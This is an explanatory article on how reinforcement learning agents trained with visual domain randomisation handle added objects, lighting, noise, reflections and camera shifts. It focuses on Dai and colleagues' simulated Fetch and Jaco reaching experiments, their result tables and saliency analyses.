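# How reinforcement learning agents trained with visual randomisation cope with local and global changes to the scene

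## Agents that see, randomised training and two kinds of visual change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. In robotics, the agent often has little information beyond a camera image, which it must turn into motor commands. Trial and error is slow on a physical robot and can damage it, so researchers usually train the agent in a simulator. Many also vary the simulator's colours, textures and lighting at random during training, a technique called domain randomisation. They hope the agent will still work when the scene looks different from anything in training, and they test this by altering the scene and counting the failures.

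### Learning to act from images

Picture a robot arm beside a table, a red ball on the table, and a fixed camera pointing at both. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which is the camera image and sometimes also proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint positions and speeds. It picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, and receives a reward, say 1 when the gripper reaches the ball and 0 otherwise. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, here a neural network with weights $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to make the expected return as large as possible:

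$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

The $r$ are the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no terms for balls or tables, so any visual processing the network develops is there because it helped to collect reward.

One image rarely contains everything the agent needs. In the video game Pong, a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, as Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. On the table, the arm may block the camera's view of the red ball. Such problems are called partially observable, and the usual remedy is memory. A recurrent network, often one with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, carries a set of numbers from each time step to the next, so that earlier images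 can influence the present action. Hausknecht and Stone trained networks with and without an LSTM on nine ordinary Atari games, then blanked the screen at random moments during play. Both kinds scored lower, but the recurrent networks kept more of their original scores.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a standard algorithm for training such policies. PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect a batch of experience and updating the network several times on that batch. For each recorded action, it estimates an advantage $A_t$, roughly how much better the action turned out than expected, and computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the old one. It then maximises the average of $\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,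 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_t)$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making an action with a positive advantage more than 20 per cent more likely than before does not increase this objective further. Without a limit of this kind, repeated updates on one batch tend to wreck the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version −0.39. The unclipped average was below zero because of a very low score on one task.

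The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a vision-language-action model as a model pretrained on images and text, then adapted to output robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. According to *FoveaVLA* (2026), developers commonly add an action-producing part to the pretrained model, train the combined model to imitate recorded robot demonstrations, and use reinforcement learning, if at all, at a later stage.

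### The reality gap and the randomised simulator

Simulators can run thousands of robots at once, but all of them simplify the real world. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between what a given policy achieves in simulation and in reality. Fast renderers often leave out lens flare, colour fringing and rolling-shutter distortion. Many simulators also model sensor noise as a simple random term of fixed size, whereas real noise varies with motion, temperature and lighting.

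Separating the two gaps opens a second way forward. Engineers can try to make the simulator more faithful, or they can accept that it is wrong and look for a policy to which the errors make no difference. Domain randomisation takes the latter course. In the notation of Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, let $\xi$ stand for a list of simulator settings. For visual randomisation these are matters of appearance, such as the colour of the table, the texture of the floor and the position of the lamps. Let $p(\xi)$ be the distribution from which the simulator draws them, and $J(\theta,\xi)$ the expected return of the policy under one particular draw. The agent then maximises

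$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

The simulator draws new settings, often at the start of each episode, and the learning algorithm uses the resulting experience as it would any other. A policy that finds the ball by its contrast with a brown table gets a lower return whenever the table is red. Over many draws, training favours policies that do not depend on the table's colour.

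The objective is an average over settings, so a policy can score well on it and still fail in some of them. Suppose that one policy always succeeds in nine settings out of ten and always fails in the tenth, while another succeeds in 85 per cent of episodes in every setting. The objective ranks the first higher, 0.90 to 0.85. Settings outside the training ranges do not affect the objective at all, so if the lamps varied between half and full power in training, performance in near darkness had no influence on the weights. In *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call testing inside the training ranges interpolation and testing outside them extrapolation, and they see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to extrapolate correctly. It sometimes does, but this has to be tested in each case.

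The obvious response is to randomise over a wider range, but this has drawbacks. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study from a different field of engineering, explains in general terms that a wider distribution covers larger errors in the simulator but makes learning harder and may yield an overcautious policy.

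Data augmentation has the same aim but edits images instead of scenes. When a simulator moves a lamp, the renderer recomputes the highlights and shadows, whereas augmentation alters the finished image by darkening it, adding noise, shifting it or covering a patch. This takes little compute and works on recordings from real cameras, which cannot be rendered again. But editing an image cannot reveal what was behind an object, and shifting it sideways moves near and far objects by the same amount, which a real camera movement does not. Kirk and colleagues class both techniques as ways of making training resemble the test, and they report that both make learning less efficient as the alterations grow stronger. In reinforcement learning, an agent that performs badly under heavy alteration also collects worse experience to learn from, so it matters when the alterations are introduced. One method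 in their survey therefore trains a first policy on mildly altered images, then trains a second policy to imitate it on strongly altered ones.

### The first tests, in 2017

Muratore and colleagues trace training in deliberately noisy simulations to work from 1995, in which Nick Jakobi and others added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors. The visual form owes much to Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), who proposed in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look to a network like one more variation.

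Their network was an object detector, trained without reinforcement learning, that took one image and output the coordinates of a geometric shape on a table. For every training image they randomised the textures of all surfaces, the number and position of the lights, and the position of the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm. They also added up to ten distractors, objects irrelevant to the task. The textures were flat colours, gradients and checks, so the images did not look realistic. They then photographed eight real shapes 60 times each: 20 times alone, 20 among distractors, and 20 with another object also hiding part of the shape (occlusion). The average error was about 1.5 cm. A robot that used two of the detectors to locate objects in clutter picked up the right one in 38 of 40 attempts.

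Tobin and colleagues also trained detectors with parts of the randomisation left out. In this comparison, the full method had an average error of 1.3 cm for an object alone, 1.8 cm among distractors and 2.4 cm under occlusion. Without distractors in training, the error was only slightly higher for an object alone, at 1.5 cm, but rose to 7.2 cm among distractors and 7.4 cm under occlusion. Testing only on objects alone would have made the two detectors look almost equally good. Keeping the camera fixed during training did less harm overall, with errors of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.9 cm in the same three conditions, and leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

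Later that year James, Davison and Johns (2017), in *Transferring End-to-End Visuomotor Control from Simulation to Real World*, moved from detecting to acting. Their network controlled a real arm that had to find a cube, grasp it and drop it into a basket. It too learned without reward, by imitating trajectories that a program had computed in simulation, about 4,000 episodes of them. The randomisation covered colours, textures, shadows, camera position and distractors. James and colleagues ran 32 trials in each condition, with these results:

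| Real scene | Reached the cube | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distractors on the table | 89% | 75% | 75% |
| Camera moving up and down | 97% | 89% | 75% |
| Bright moving spotlight | 84% | 56% | 56% |

The three columns show at which stage of the task performance dropped. Under the spotlight, the arm usually still got within about 2 cm of the cube but then missed the grasp, which requires more precision. With distractors, most failures happened when the cube was closest to them.

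Here too, the most informative tests left out one part of the method. A network trained without distractors completed every trial on a clear table but none on a cluttered one, where it often ignored the cube and went straight to the basket. When the camera stayed fixed during training, success on the unchanged real scene fell to 3 per cent, because nobody could place the real camera exactly where the simulated one was. Removing the LSTM reduced full-task success to zero, although the arm still grasped the cube in 56 per cent of trials. The image often did not show whether the gripper was closed, so without memory the arm would hover over the cube or keep trying to close a gripper that already held it.

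### Local and global, appearance and viewpoint

The division of test changes into local and global comes from Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), who applied it to simulated arms in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. If somebody puts a yellow ball next to the red ball on the table, one patch of the image changes and the rest stays the same, so the change is local. A mug that hides half of the red ball is also a local change, but it removes information, whereas the yellow ball adds something misleading. If somebody dims the lamp or knocks the camera's stand, almost every pixel changes, so the change is global.

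Those last two events pose different problems for the policy. Dimming the lamp is an appearance change, which alters colours and brightness but leaves the ball in the same place in the image. If the network has learned to reach left when the ball is in the lower left corner, that response still works, provided the network can detect the ball in dimmer light. Sliding the camera 20 cm to one side is a viewpoint change. The ball is as red and as easy to find as before, but it appears somewhere else in the image, so the learned response sends the gripper to the wrong spot. Randomising colours gives an agent no practice with viewpoint changes.

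The distinction between local and global changes is not always clear. Dai and colleagues count a table that becomes shiny as a global change, although the arm's reflection in it is somewhat like a distractor. The category also doesn't determine by itself how hard a test is. James and colleagues had varied the camera's position in training and moved it by only about 5 cm in the test, and their controller coped better with that change of viewpoint than with the spotlight, which changed the scene's appearance.

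### Zero-shot tests and hidden cues

All of these are zero-shot tests as Kirk and colleagues define the term. The policy meets conditions that were absent from training, and it may not train on them or use data from them beforehand. Robotics researchers usually measure the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. Kirk and colleagues also define a generalisation gap, the average return under training conditions minus the average return under test conditions. Researchers long reported only the average return under training conditions. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this practice leads to choosing the wrong algorithm when generalisation is the aim.

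A high score under training conditions also doesn't show which visual cues an agent uses. If the ball is the only red object in the training scenes, a policy that reaches for anything red takes the same actions and earns the same reward as one that reaches only for round red objects. Further training episodes won't distinguish the two policies, but a test with a red cube on the table will, because only the first policy reaches for it. Some of Dai and colleagues' agents had near-perfect scores in familiar scenes, but a test of this kind showed that they depended mainly on colour.

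Randomisation removes only the cues it varies. If the table, the floor and the arm change colour from one episode to the next while the ball stays red, redness becomes the most dependable signal in the scene, and training is likely to strengthen the policy's reliance on it. Tobin and colleagues also randomised the colour of the target object, so their detector had to rely on shape and size.

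## Two simulated robot arms tested on eight changes to the scene

In an experiment close to the case just described, Dai and colleagues changed the colour of nearly everything in the picture during training but kept the ball red. They released the work as a preprint in 2019 and revised it in February 2020. A peer-reviewed version, with Tamara Gerbert as an additional author, appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2022. The figures below come from the 2020 preprint, and some may differ in the journal version.

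Researchers were already using agents of this kind on real robots, but had mostly studied only how well the agents did their task. Dai and colleagues wanted to know how the agents worked. As part of that study, they ran what they call unit tests, a software engineering term for small checks of one thing at a time. Each test changes only one property of the scene.

### Forty agents and a red ball

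The experiment simulated two robot arms: the Fetch, which is part of a mobile robot, and the Jaco, which Kinova makes as an assistive device. In both simulations, a red ball appears at a random position, and the agent has to bring the end of the arm to within 10 cm of the ball's centre.

The Fetch's ball can be anywhere in a 21 by 31 cm area of a table, and the agent moves the gripper by up to 5 cm at a time along each of three axes. The Jaco's task is harder. Its ball can be anywhere in a cube with 40 cm sides, so the agent must also judge height and depth from a flat picture. The agent controls the speeds of six joints instead of the position of the hand, and the arm looks much the same all over, so its parts are hard to tell apart.

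Every agent received a 64 by 64 pixel colour image from one fixed camera. Half also received proprioception, meaning joint readings, as 30 numbers for the Fetch and 18 for the Jaco. The other half, called image-only agents below, had to find both the ball and their own arm in the image. Two convolutional layers, which respond to small visual patterns, processed the image, and any joint readings entered the network after these layers. An LSTM layer gave the agents memory.

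The agents learned by PPO, with a reward of 1 for reaching the ball and 0 otherwise. Training ran for up to 20 million time steps, or about five weeks of robot time at the simulated control rate, and took a day on one graphics card. There were eight set-ups, since each of the two robots was trained with and without randomisation and with and without proprioception. Dai and colleagues trained five agents in each set-up, 40 in total, from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial weights and the chance events of its training.

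The tests used a fixed grid of ball positions instead of random ones, with 80 positions for the Fetch and 250 for the Jaco. They also cut the time allowed from 100 steps to 20 (three seconds), so that an arm moving aimlessly would seldom touch the ball by luck. Each score below summarises 400 attempts for the Fetch or 1,250 for the Jaco.

The 10 cm tolerance is generous, especially on the Fetch's small table. A circle of that radius in the middle of the target area covers 314 of its 651 square centimetres, so a gripper that ignored the camera and always went to the middle would come close enough to nearly half of the possible ball positions. In the Jaco's cube, it would do so for about 7 per cent of them. A Fetch score near zero is therefore worse than an agent could get without using the camera.

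### What the training scenes left out

For the randomised agents, the simulator changed the colours, textures and colour gradients of the robot, table, floor and background at the start of each episode and at every time step. The table could turn from green to purple while the arm was reaching for the ball. Only the ball kept its appearance. All 40 agents started their episodes from random positions, and the physics of the simulation stayed the same.

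Dai and colleagues deliberately left several kinds of variation out of the training scenes. No training scene contained a second object, the lighting on the ball never varied, surfaces never reflected anything, and the camera never moved. They acknowledge that an engineer who expected clutter or poor light could add them to the training scenes, but they wanted to study what happens when nobody has been able to do that. In the terms of Kirk and colleagues, these are tests of extrapolation.

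Three of the eight changes are local, and each adds one object to the scene. Two of the objects are a yellow ball and a blue ball, which have the same size and shape as the red target ball. Their colours matter because a camera records each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so the yellow ball looks much like the target in the red channel, while the blue ball leaves that channel dark. The third object is a red cube as wide as the target, which differs from it only in shape.

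Four changes are global. Dai and colleagues dimmed the main lamp, from 1.2 to 0.1 in the simulator's units for the Jaco and from 0.8 to zero for the Fetch. They added noise drawn from the normal distribution $N(0, 0.25)$ to the image. They made the table in front of the Fetch reflective, so that it mirrors the arm, and did the same to the ground under the Jaco, which mirrors both the arm and the ball. They also moved the camera 20 cm. The eighth change makes the robot invisible, which doesn't happen in reality but gives an indication of whether an agent needs to see its own arm.

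The tables show the share of balls reached, averaged over the five agents in each set-up. "Standard" means the simulator's ordinary visuals with no change made. For the Fetch:

| Test | Unrandomised, image only | Unrandomised, with proprioception | Randomised, image only | Randomised, with proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Yellow ball added | 0.993 | 0.875 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
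| Blue ball added | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.997 |
| Red cube added | 0.775 | 0.243 | 0.913 | 0.963 |
| Dim light | 0.467 | 0.325 | 0.893 | 0.983 |
| Noise | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| Reflective table | 0.447 | 0.570 | 0.972 | 0.985 |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.093 | 0.153 |
| Invisible robot | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.023 |

And for the Jaco:

| Test | Unrandomised, image only | Unrandomised, with proprioception | Randomised, image only | Randomised, with proprioception |
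|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.650 | 0.991 |
| Yellow ball added | 0.281 | 0.451 | 0.640 | 0.987 |
| Blue ball added | 0.720 | 0.914 | 0.650 | 0.991 |
| Red cube added | 0.274 | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.970 |
| Dim light | 0.874 | 0.587 | 0.473 | 0.442 |
| Noise | 0.635 | 0.478 | 0.575 | 0.896 |
| Reflective ground | 0.734 | 0.618 | 0.429 | 0.946 |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.394 | 0.399 | 0.141 | 0.356 |
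| Invisible robot | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.916 |

### Failing in the plain scene

All 40 agents were close to perfect under the conditions in which they had trained. The unrandomised agents had trained with the standard visuals, while the randomised agents had trained with constantly changing colours and first saw the standard visuals in the test. Most of the randomised agents still did well, but the image-only Jaco agents missed about a third of the balls (the 0.650 in the top rows), even though the plain scene looks easier to a human. The best of these five agents still missed about a fifth.

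Dai and colleagues tested whether flickering textures caused the gap. Textures changed at every time step in training, so the agents might have come to rely on the flicker to distinguish the steady red ball from everything else. The researchers therefore trained further agents on scenes whose appearance changed only at the start of each episode. The gap was the same, which rules out the flicker. They did not find the actual cause and recommend further study.

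They describe the result as overfitting to the randomised visuals, and at one point they put "overfitting" in quotation marks. The word usually means that a model has learned the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. The quotation marks seem right, since these agents can hardly have memorised particular scenes when the simulator kept producing new ones. The agents had adapted to the randomised style of image as a whole, and the plain scene lay outside it. Tobin and colleagues had hoped for enough variety to cover the real world, but here the variety did not cover even the simulator's default appearance. An engineer who looked only at scores from the randomised scenes would have missed the problem, because the agents were near-perfect there.

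The low starting point also makes the rest of that column hard to read. With the red cube in view, the randomised image-only Jaco agents score 0.636, which looks poor beside the 0.970 of the agents with proprioception. But they reached only 0.650 of the balls without the cube. A simple correction is to divide the score under the change by the standard score:

$$\text{retained share}=\frac{\text{success under the change}}{\text{standard success}}=\frac{0.636}{0.650}\approx 0.98$$

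With the cube, these agents kept about 98 per cent of their success rate, while the unrandomised image-only agents kept about 28 per cent (0.274 / 0.995). Both set-ups had trouble with at least one change, but only the unrandomised agents had trouble with the cube.

Dividing by the original score can also reverse an apparent advantage. When the camera moves, the randomised image-only Jaco agents drop from 0.650 to 0.141, and the unrandomised ones from 0.995 to 0.394. The paper gives these as falls of about 50 and 60 points, which makes the randomised agents look slightly less sensitive. But they kept only 22 per cent of their original score, while the unrandomised agents kept 40 per cent. The retained share has a drawback too, since an agent that fails equally often in every test scores perfectly on this measure. Anybody choosing an agent for real work would also need the plain success rate.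 Dai and colleagues caution that the size of the fall is an awkward way to compare different agents, and put more weight on how a single agent's score changes from test to test.

### Joint readings and the invisible arm

With proprioception, the gap on the Jaco disappears, and the randomised agents score 0.991 in the plain scene. The invisible-robot test suggests that this is because they no longer need the image to locate the arm. To steer the arm to the ball, an image-only agent has to locate both in the image, and the plain arm looks different from the recoloured arms it was trained on. With joint readings, an agent needs the image only to locate the ball, which looks much the same as it did in training.

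The randomised Jaco agents with proprioception appear to rely on their joint readings to locate the arm. When Dai and colleagues made the arm transparent, these agents still reached 91.6% of the balls, while unrandomised Jaco agents with proprioception reached 0.1%. Both had the same network and inputs, so the difference must come from the training scenes. If the arm always looks the same, the image shows its position as reliably as the readings do, so training doesn't favour the readings. The readings become much more reliable than the image when the arm changes colour several times a second.

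The Fetch results fit this account less well. The randomised Fetch agents with proprioception scored only 0.023 with the arm invisible, although they had no difficulty in the plain scene. Dai and colleagues think randomisation has less effect on the Fetch task because the task is simple.

A high score on this test is more informative than a low one. An agent that reaches 92 per cent of the balls with no arm in the picture cannot depend on seeing its arm. An agent that reaches none may depend on seeing it, or the strange image may have disrupted its behaviour in some other way, which Dai and colleagues say they cannot rule out. The Fetch results give some support to this second explanation. Six of the eight set-ups scored below 0.01, including three on the Fetch, where moving blindly to the middle of the table would have scored far higher. Agents that had only lost sight of the gripper might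 be expected to hit a few balls by accident.

### Added objects and the colour red

The unrandomised Jaco agents show most clearly that a policy can rely on a simple cue when the scene never changes. A blue ball reduced their scores to 0.720 without proprioception and 0.914 with it. A yellow ball reduced them to 0.281 and 0.451, and a red cube to 0.274 and 0.258. The yellow ball and the red cube, which lowered the scores most, both have red in their colour, and Dai and colleagues infer that these agents mainly looked for a large amount of red. The Jaco's training scene has a green floor, so looking for red would usually have been enough to find the ball.

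The Fetch agents trained without randomisation had little trouble telling yellow from red, but how much they confused the cube with the ball depended on their inputs. With the cube present, agents with only the image scored 0.775, while those that also had proprioception scored 0.243. Dai and colleagues suggest that agents without joint readings had to develop better vision to find their own gripper, and that this also helped them distinguish shapes. This is plausible, but the Jaco results do not support it, since the cube harmed both kinds of agent equally and the yellow ball harmed the image-only agents more.

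The success rate does not show what the failing arms did. They may have gone to the cube, stopped halfway between the two red objects, or moved back and forth until time ran out. Some successes are doubtful too, because an arm heading for the cube still succeeds if the ball is within 10 cm of its path.

Randomised agents hardly reacted to any of the three objects. The red cube brought the Fetch agents down to 0.913 and 0.963, and the Jaco agents with proprioception to 0.970. So small an effect is surprising because the ball's colour was the only one that never varied in training. It is probably explained by the random colours including reds. A policy that reached for anything red would have reached for the wrong thing whenever the floor or the arm was red, so training would have pushed it to also use another feature of the ball, such as its outline.

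### Nine positions for the added object

That answer depends on the scores with the red cube being sound, and a further test in the same preprint casts doubt on them. To check whether the results depended on where the added object stood, Dai and colleagues tested the best agent from each set-up with the yellow ball and the red cube in nine different places, on the table for the Fetch and on the ground for the Jaco. The standard deviations were small, between 0.02 and 0.11, so they conclude that position has very little influence.

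The averages, however, are far from those of the main test:

| Set-up | Yellow ball, main test | Yellow ball, nine positions | Red cube, main test | Red cube, nine positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, unrandomised, image only | 0.993 | 0.79 | 0.775 | 0.44 |
| Fetch, unrandomised, with proprioception | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.243 | 0.35 |
| Fetch, randomised, image only | 0.970 | 0.84 | 0.913 | 0.50 |
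| Fetch, randomised, with proprioception | 0.995 | 0.86 | 0.963 | 0.49 |
| Jaco, unrandomised, image only | 0.281 | 0.31 | 0.274 | 0.18 |
| Jaco, unrandomised, with proprioception | 0.451 | 0.45 | 0.258 | 0.20 |
| Jaco, randomised, image only | 0.640 | 0.69 | 0.636 | 0.41 |
| Jaco, randomised, with proprioception | 0.987 | 0.91 | 0.970 | 0.46 |

In the bottom row, the five randomised Jaco agents with proprioception reached an average of 0.970 of the balls with the red cube present in the main test, but the best of them reached 0.46 when the cube stood in the nine positions. The choice of agent cannot explain this difference. No score can exceed 1, so five scores can average 0.970 only if the lowest is at least 0.85, and whichever agent was chosen had therefore done well in the main test.

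Variation among the nine positions does not explain the discrepancy either. In any set of nine numbers, none can lie more than $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, standard deviations from the mean. The mean here is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so no position can have scored more than about 0.72, assuming that the standard deviation describes the spread across positions. Either the cube in the main test stood somewhere unlike all nine positions, or the two tests differed in some other way. The preprint does not mention the discrepancy.

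If the cube's position caused the difference in scores, then position matters a great deal, contrary to what Dai and colleagues conclude. The small spread in scores across nine positions shows only that those nine were about equally difficult. Perhaps the cube was off to one side in the main test and among the balls in the nine positions. That would agree with James and colleagues, whose real arm failed most often when the distractors were close to the target cube. But a larger cube or a different time limit could also have lowered the scores, and the published numbers do not show which explanation is right.

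Randomised agents still did better than unrandomised ones in the nine positions, with both objects on both robots. With the red cube, the advantage on the Jaco is still large, at 0.41 against 0.18 for image-only agents and 0.46 against 0.20 for agents with proprioception. On the Fetch it shrinks, with 0.50 against 0.44 for image-only agents and 0.49 against 0.35 for agents with proprioception.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that randomised agents can tell the ball from the cube. Their scores in the nine positions lie between 0.41 and 0.50, about what an agent would get by picking one of two red objects at random. The yellow ball lowered their scores much less, so it seems safe to say that they can ignore an object of another colour. The two tests give conflicting evidence on whether they recognise shape.

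### Dim light, noise, reflections and a moved camera

Dai and colleagues conclude that randomising colours and textures helps with local changes but does not reliably help with global ones. The main results mostly support this. With an added object, randomised agents kept at least 92 per cent of their standard success in all twelve cases (three objects and four set-ups). Under the global changes they kept between 9 and 100 per cent. They kept a larger share than the corresponding unrandomised agents in ten of the twelve local cases and ten of the sixteen global ones. In the two local exceptions, both on the Fetch, the difference was about one percentage point. Dai and colleagues also write that randomised agents were "nearly always more robust", which is too strong because it was true in only twenty of the twenty-eight cases.

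Five of the six global exceptions concern the Jaco, so the robot matters as much as the kind of change. On the Fetch, randomisation helped considerably with two global changes that the agents had not seen in training. In dim light, the randomised agents reached 0.893 and 0.983 of the balls, against 0.467 and 0.325 for the unrandomised ones. With a reflective table, they reached 0.972 and 0.985, against 0.447 and 0.570. The result with reflections makes sense because the randomised agents had practised ignoring patterns on the table, and a reflection of the arm is another pattern. Noise had little effect on any of the Fetch agents.

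On the Jaco, dim light had the opposite effect. Unrandomised agents scored 0.874 with the image alone and 0.587 with proprioception, while randomised agents scored 0.473 and 0.442. The randomised agents also kept less of their standard success, 73 and 45 per cent compared with 88 and 59 per cent for the unrandomised ones. Dai and colleagues find it unsurprising that randomisation failed to help with some global changes, since their training scenes never varied the lighting on the target. The randomised agents had therefore seen dark floors in training but never a dark ball. The same was true of the randomised Fetch agents, yet they coped almost perfectly. The dimming tests, scenery and camera views all differed between the two robots, so the results do not show which difference was decisive.

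Joint readings sometimes made an agent less robust. Among the Jaco agents trained without randomisation, those with proprioception did worse than the image-only ones in dim light, in noise (0.478 against 0.635) and with a reflective floor (0.618 against 0.734). For dim light, Dai and colleagues offer the same explanation as for the Fetch and the cube: an agent that must find its own arm in the image develops more complex visual processing, and simpler processing fails sooner when contrast drops. They recommend training a policy that combines two kinds of input to withstand the loss of either.

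With randomisation, the Jaco agents with proprioception scored higher than the image-only agents under noise (0.896 against 0.575) and reflections (0.946 against 0.429), the reverse of the order without randomisation. Noise lowered the scores of both randomised groups by about ten points, while the unrandomised groups lost 36 and 52 points.

Moving the camera severely reduced performance in every set-up. No group of Fetch agents scored above 0.153, and the unrandomised image-only agents reached about 3 balls in 400 attempts. The size of the move, 20 cm, helps to explain this. A policy that ties each place in the image to a fixed place on the table will miss the ball by roughly the same distance, which is twice the permitted error. An agent would have coped better if it compared the gripper with the ball in the image and kept closing the distance between them, because a moved camera shifts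 both in much the same way. The Fetch scores suggest that few of the agents had learned to do this, which their training had not required.

Three of the four Jaco set-ups still scored between 0.356 and 0.399 after the camera moved. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the Jaco agents had learned to tolerate some displacement of the image, perhaps because reaching for a ball in three dimensions requires a better understanding of space. However, the comparison between the two robots is loose, because their cameras moved along different axes and a 20 cm shift changes the picture less when the camera is further from the scene. Randomising colours brought no benefit to the Jaco agents in this test. The randomised agents scored 0.141 and 0.356 after the move, and the unrandomised ones scored 0.394 and 0.399.

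## What randomisation changed inside the arm-reaching networks

A success rate shows whether an arm reached the ball, but little about how. Dai and colleagues also examined the weights and internal activity of all 40 agents. They used several methods, partly because they doubted that any single one would be reliable.

### Covering the image one patch at a time

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that affect a network's output. Dai and colleagues tried three ways of making such maps and judged by eye that occlusion worked best. The procedure covers one small patch of the image, runs the network, measures how far the output has moved, and repeats this with the patch in every position. The saliency of the point at row $m$ and column $n$ is

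$$S_{m,n}=\lVert F(x)-F(x^{\text{occ}}_{m,n})\rVert_2$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{\text{occ}}_{m,n}$ is the same image with a patch centred on that point covered, and $F$ is the list of numbers from which the policy computes the probability of each action. The double bars are the straight-line distance between the two lists. The patch was a circle with a 5-pixel radius, and the image was 64 pixels wide.

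The result depends on what fills the patch. A grey square can look like a grey object, so earlier researchers blurred the patch instead. The blur was meant to remove information, but some of the arm agents mistook the blurred spot for the target ball, so the map marked places where there was nothing important.

Dai and colleagues therefore averaged many images from ordinary test episodes and filled the patch with the matching part of the average. The ball almost disappears from this average because its position differs between episodes. Covering the ball this way shows the network roughly the same scene without a ball, and covering bare table changes very little. The choice of filling still matters. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of vision-language-action models, covers image regions with several fillings because each removes different visual cues.

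The saliency maps suggest that most of the Fetch agents used the image to locate their own gripper. This included the unrandomised agent with proprioception, although it had exact joint readings. Only the randomised agent with proprioception showed no saliency on the gripper, which suggests that it relied on the readings alone. Yet agents of this kind nearly always failed when the arm was invisible. The unfamiliar image may have caused these failures, or the agent may have used the image of the arm in a way the map didn't show. Occlusion covers one small patch at a time, so if an agent can work out the arm's position from either the elbow or the wrist, covering one of them has little effect, while making the whole arm invisible removes both.

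The saliency maps also did not match the test scores. One Jaco agent trained without randomisation, which received only the image, showed high saliency on the red cube, while another that also received proprioception showed hardly any. Yet the cube had reduced the success rates of both set-ups by almost the same amount. The maps come from the best agent in each set-up and the success rates from all five agents, but that probably doesn't explain the mismatch, because the two best agents also scored almost the same with the cube in nine positions.

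Among the randomised Fetch agents, the cube was salient only for the agent with proprioception, but success dropped more in the image-only set-up. Neither mismatch is very surprising, because the formula measures how much the network's output changes. A large change may leave the preferred action unchanged, while a small change in the wrong direction, repeated over 20 steps, can take the arm to the wrong object.

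### Whether saliency predicts robustness

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already found a similar problem in video games. They trained agents on Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, and saliency maps marked the displayed score as important. They changed the display in four ways, for instance by holding it fixed or replacing it with random numbers. The agents' rewards fell by differing amounts, but saliency on the display hardly changed. The changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated (0.041 to 0.274).

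Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps, and found that three of them were backed by further experimental evidence. They object that covering or blurring a patch produces an image the game could never display, so the network's response to it may not be meaningful. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing these by changing the scene itself, as the red cube and yellow ball tests do.

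Later researchers have had more success by measuring saliency over many images. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency that fell on each object in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks. Agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60 per cent of it on the bricks, while those trained with PPO and A2C had about 20 per cent. When the bricks changed colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the PPO and A2C agents played as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks did not make any of the agents play worse.

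Saliency matched a particular weakness well, and the match held with three other ways of computing saliency. But the comparison covers four algorithms in one game, so it does not show that the method would pick out the more fragile of two PPO agents.

In the same study, Beylier and colleagues also trained PPO agents to press coloured buttons with a simulated human arm. Proprioception influenced the agents more than vision when the buttons never moved. When the buttons were shifted by up to 10 cm during training, the agents relied more on seeing them but performed much worse. This agrees with the explanation for the Jaco's invisible arm, in which variation during training determines which input is dependable.

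Evidence from robots trained by imitation is mixed. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) studied policies that use large pretrained vision networks to process images. Attention weights in these networks set how much each region of the image contributes. Success under new lighting and table textures had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of attention on the robot and the relevant objects, and −0.87 with the entropy of the attention, a measure of how widely it is spread.

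Tsagkas and colleagues measured attention on the original demonstrations, so an engineer could in principle compute these figures before the scene changes. However, they pooled policies with and without an extra attention layer designed to improve robustness, so part of the correlation may reflect the benefit of that layer.

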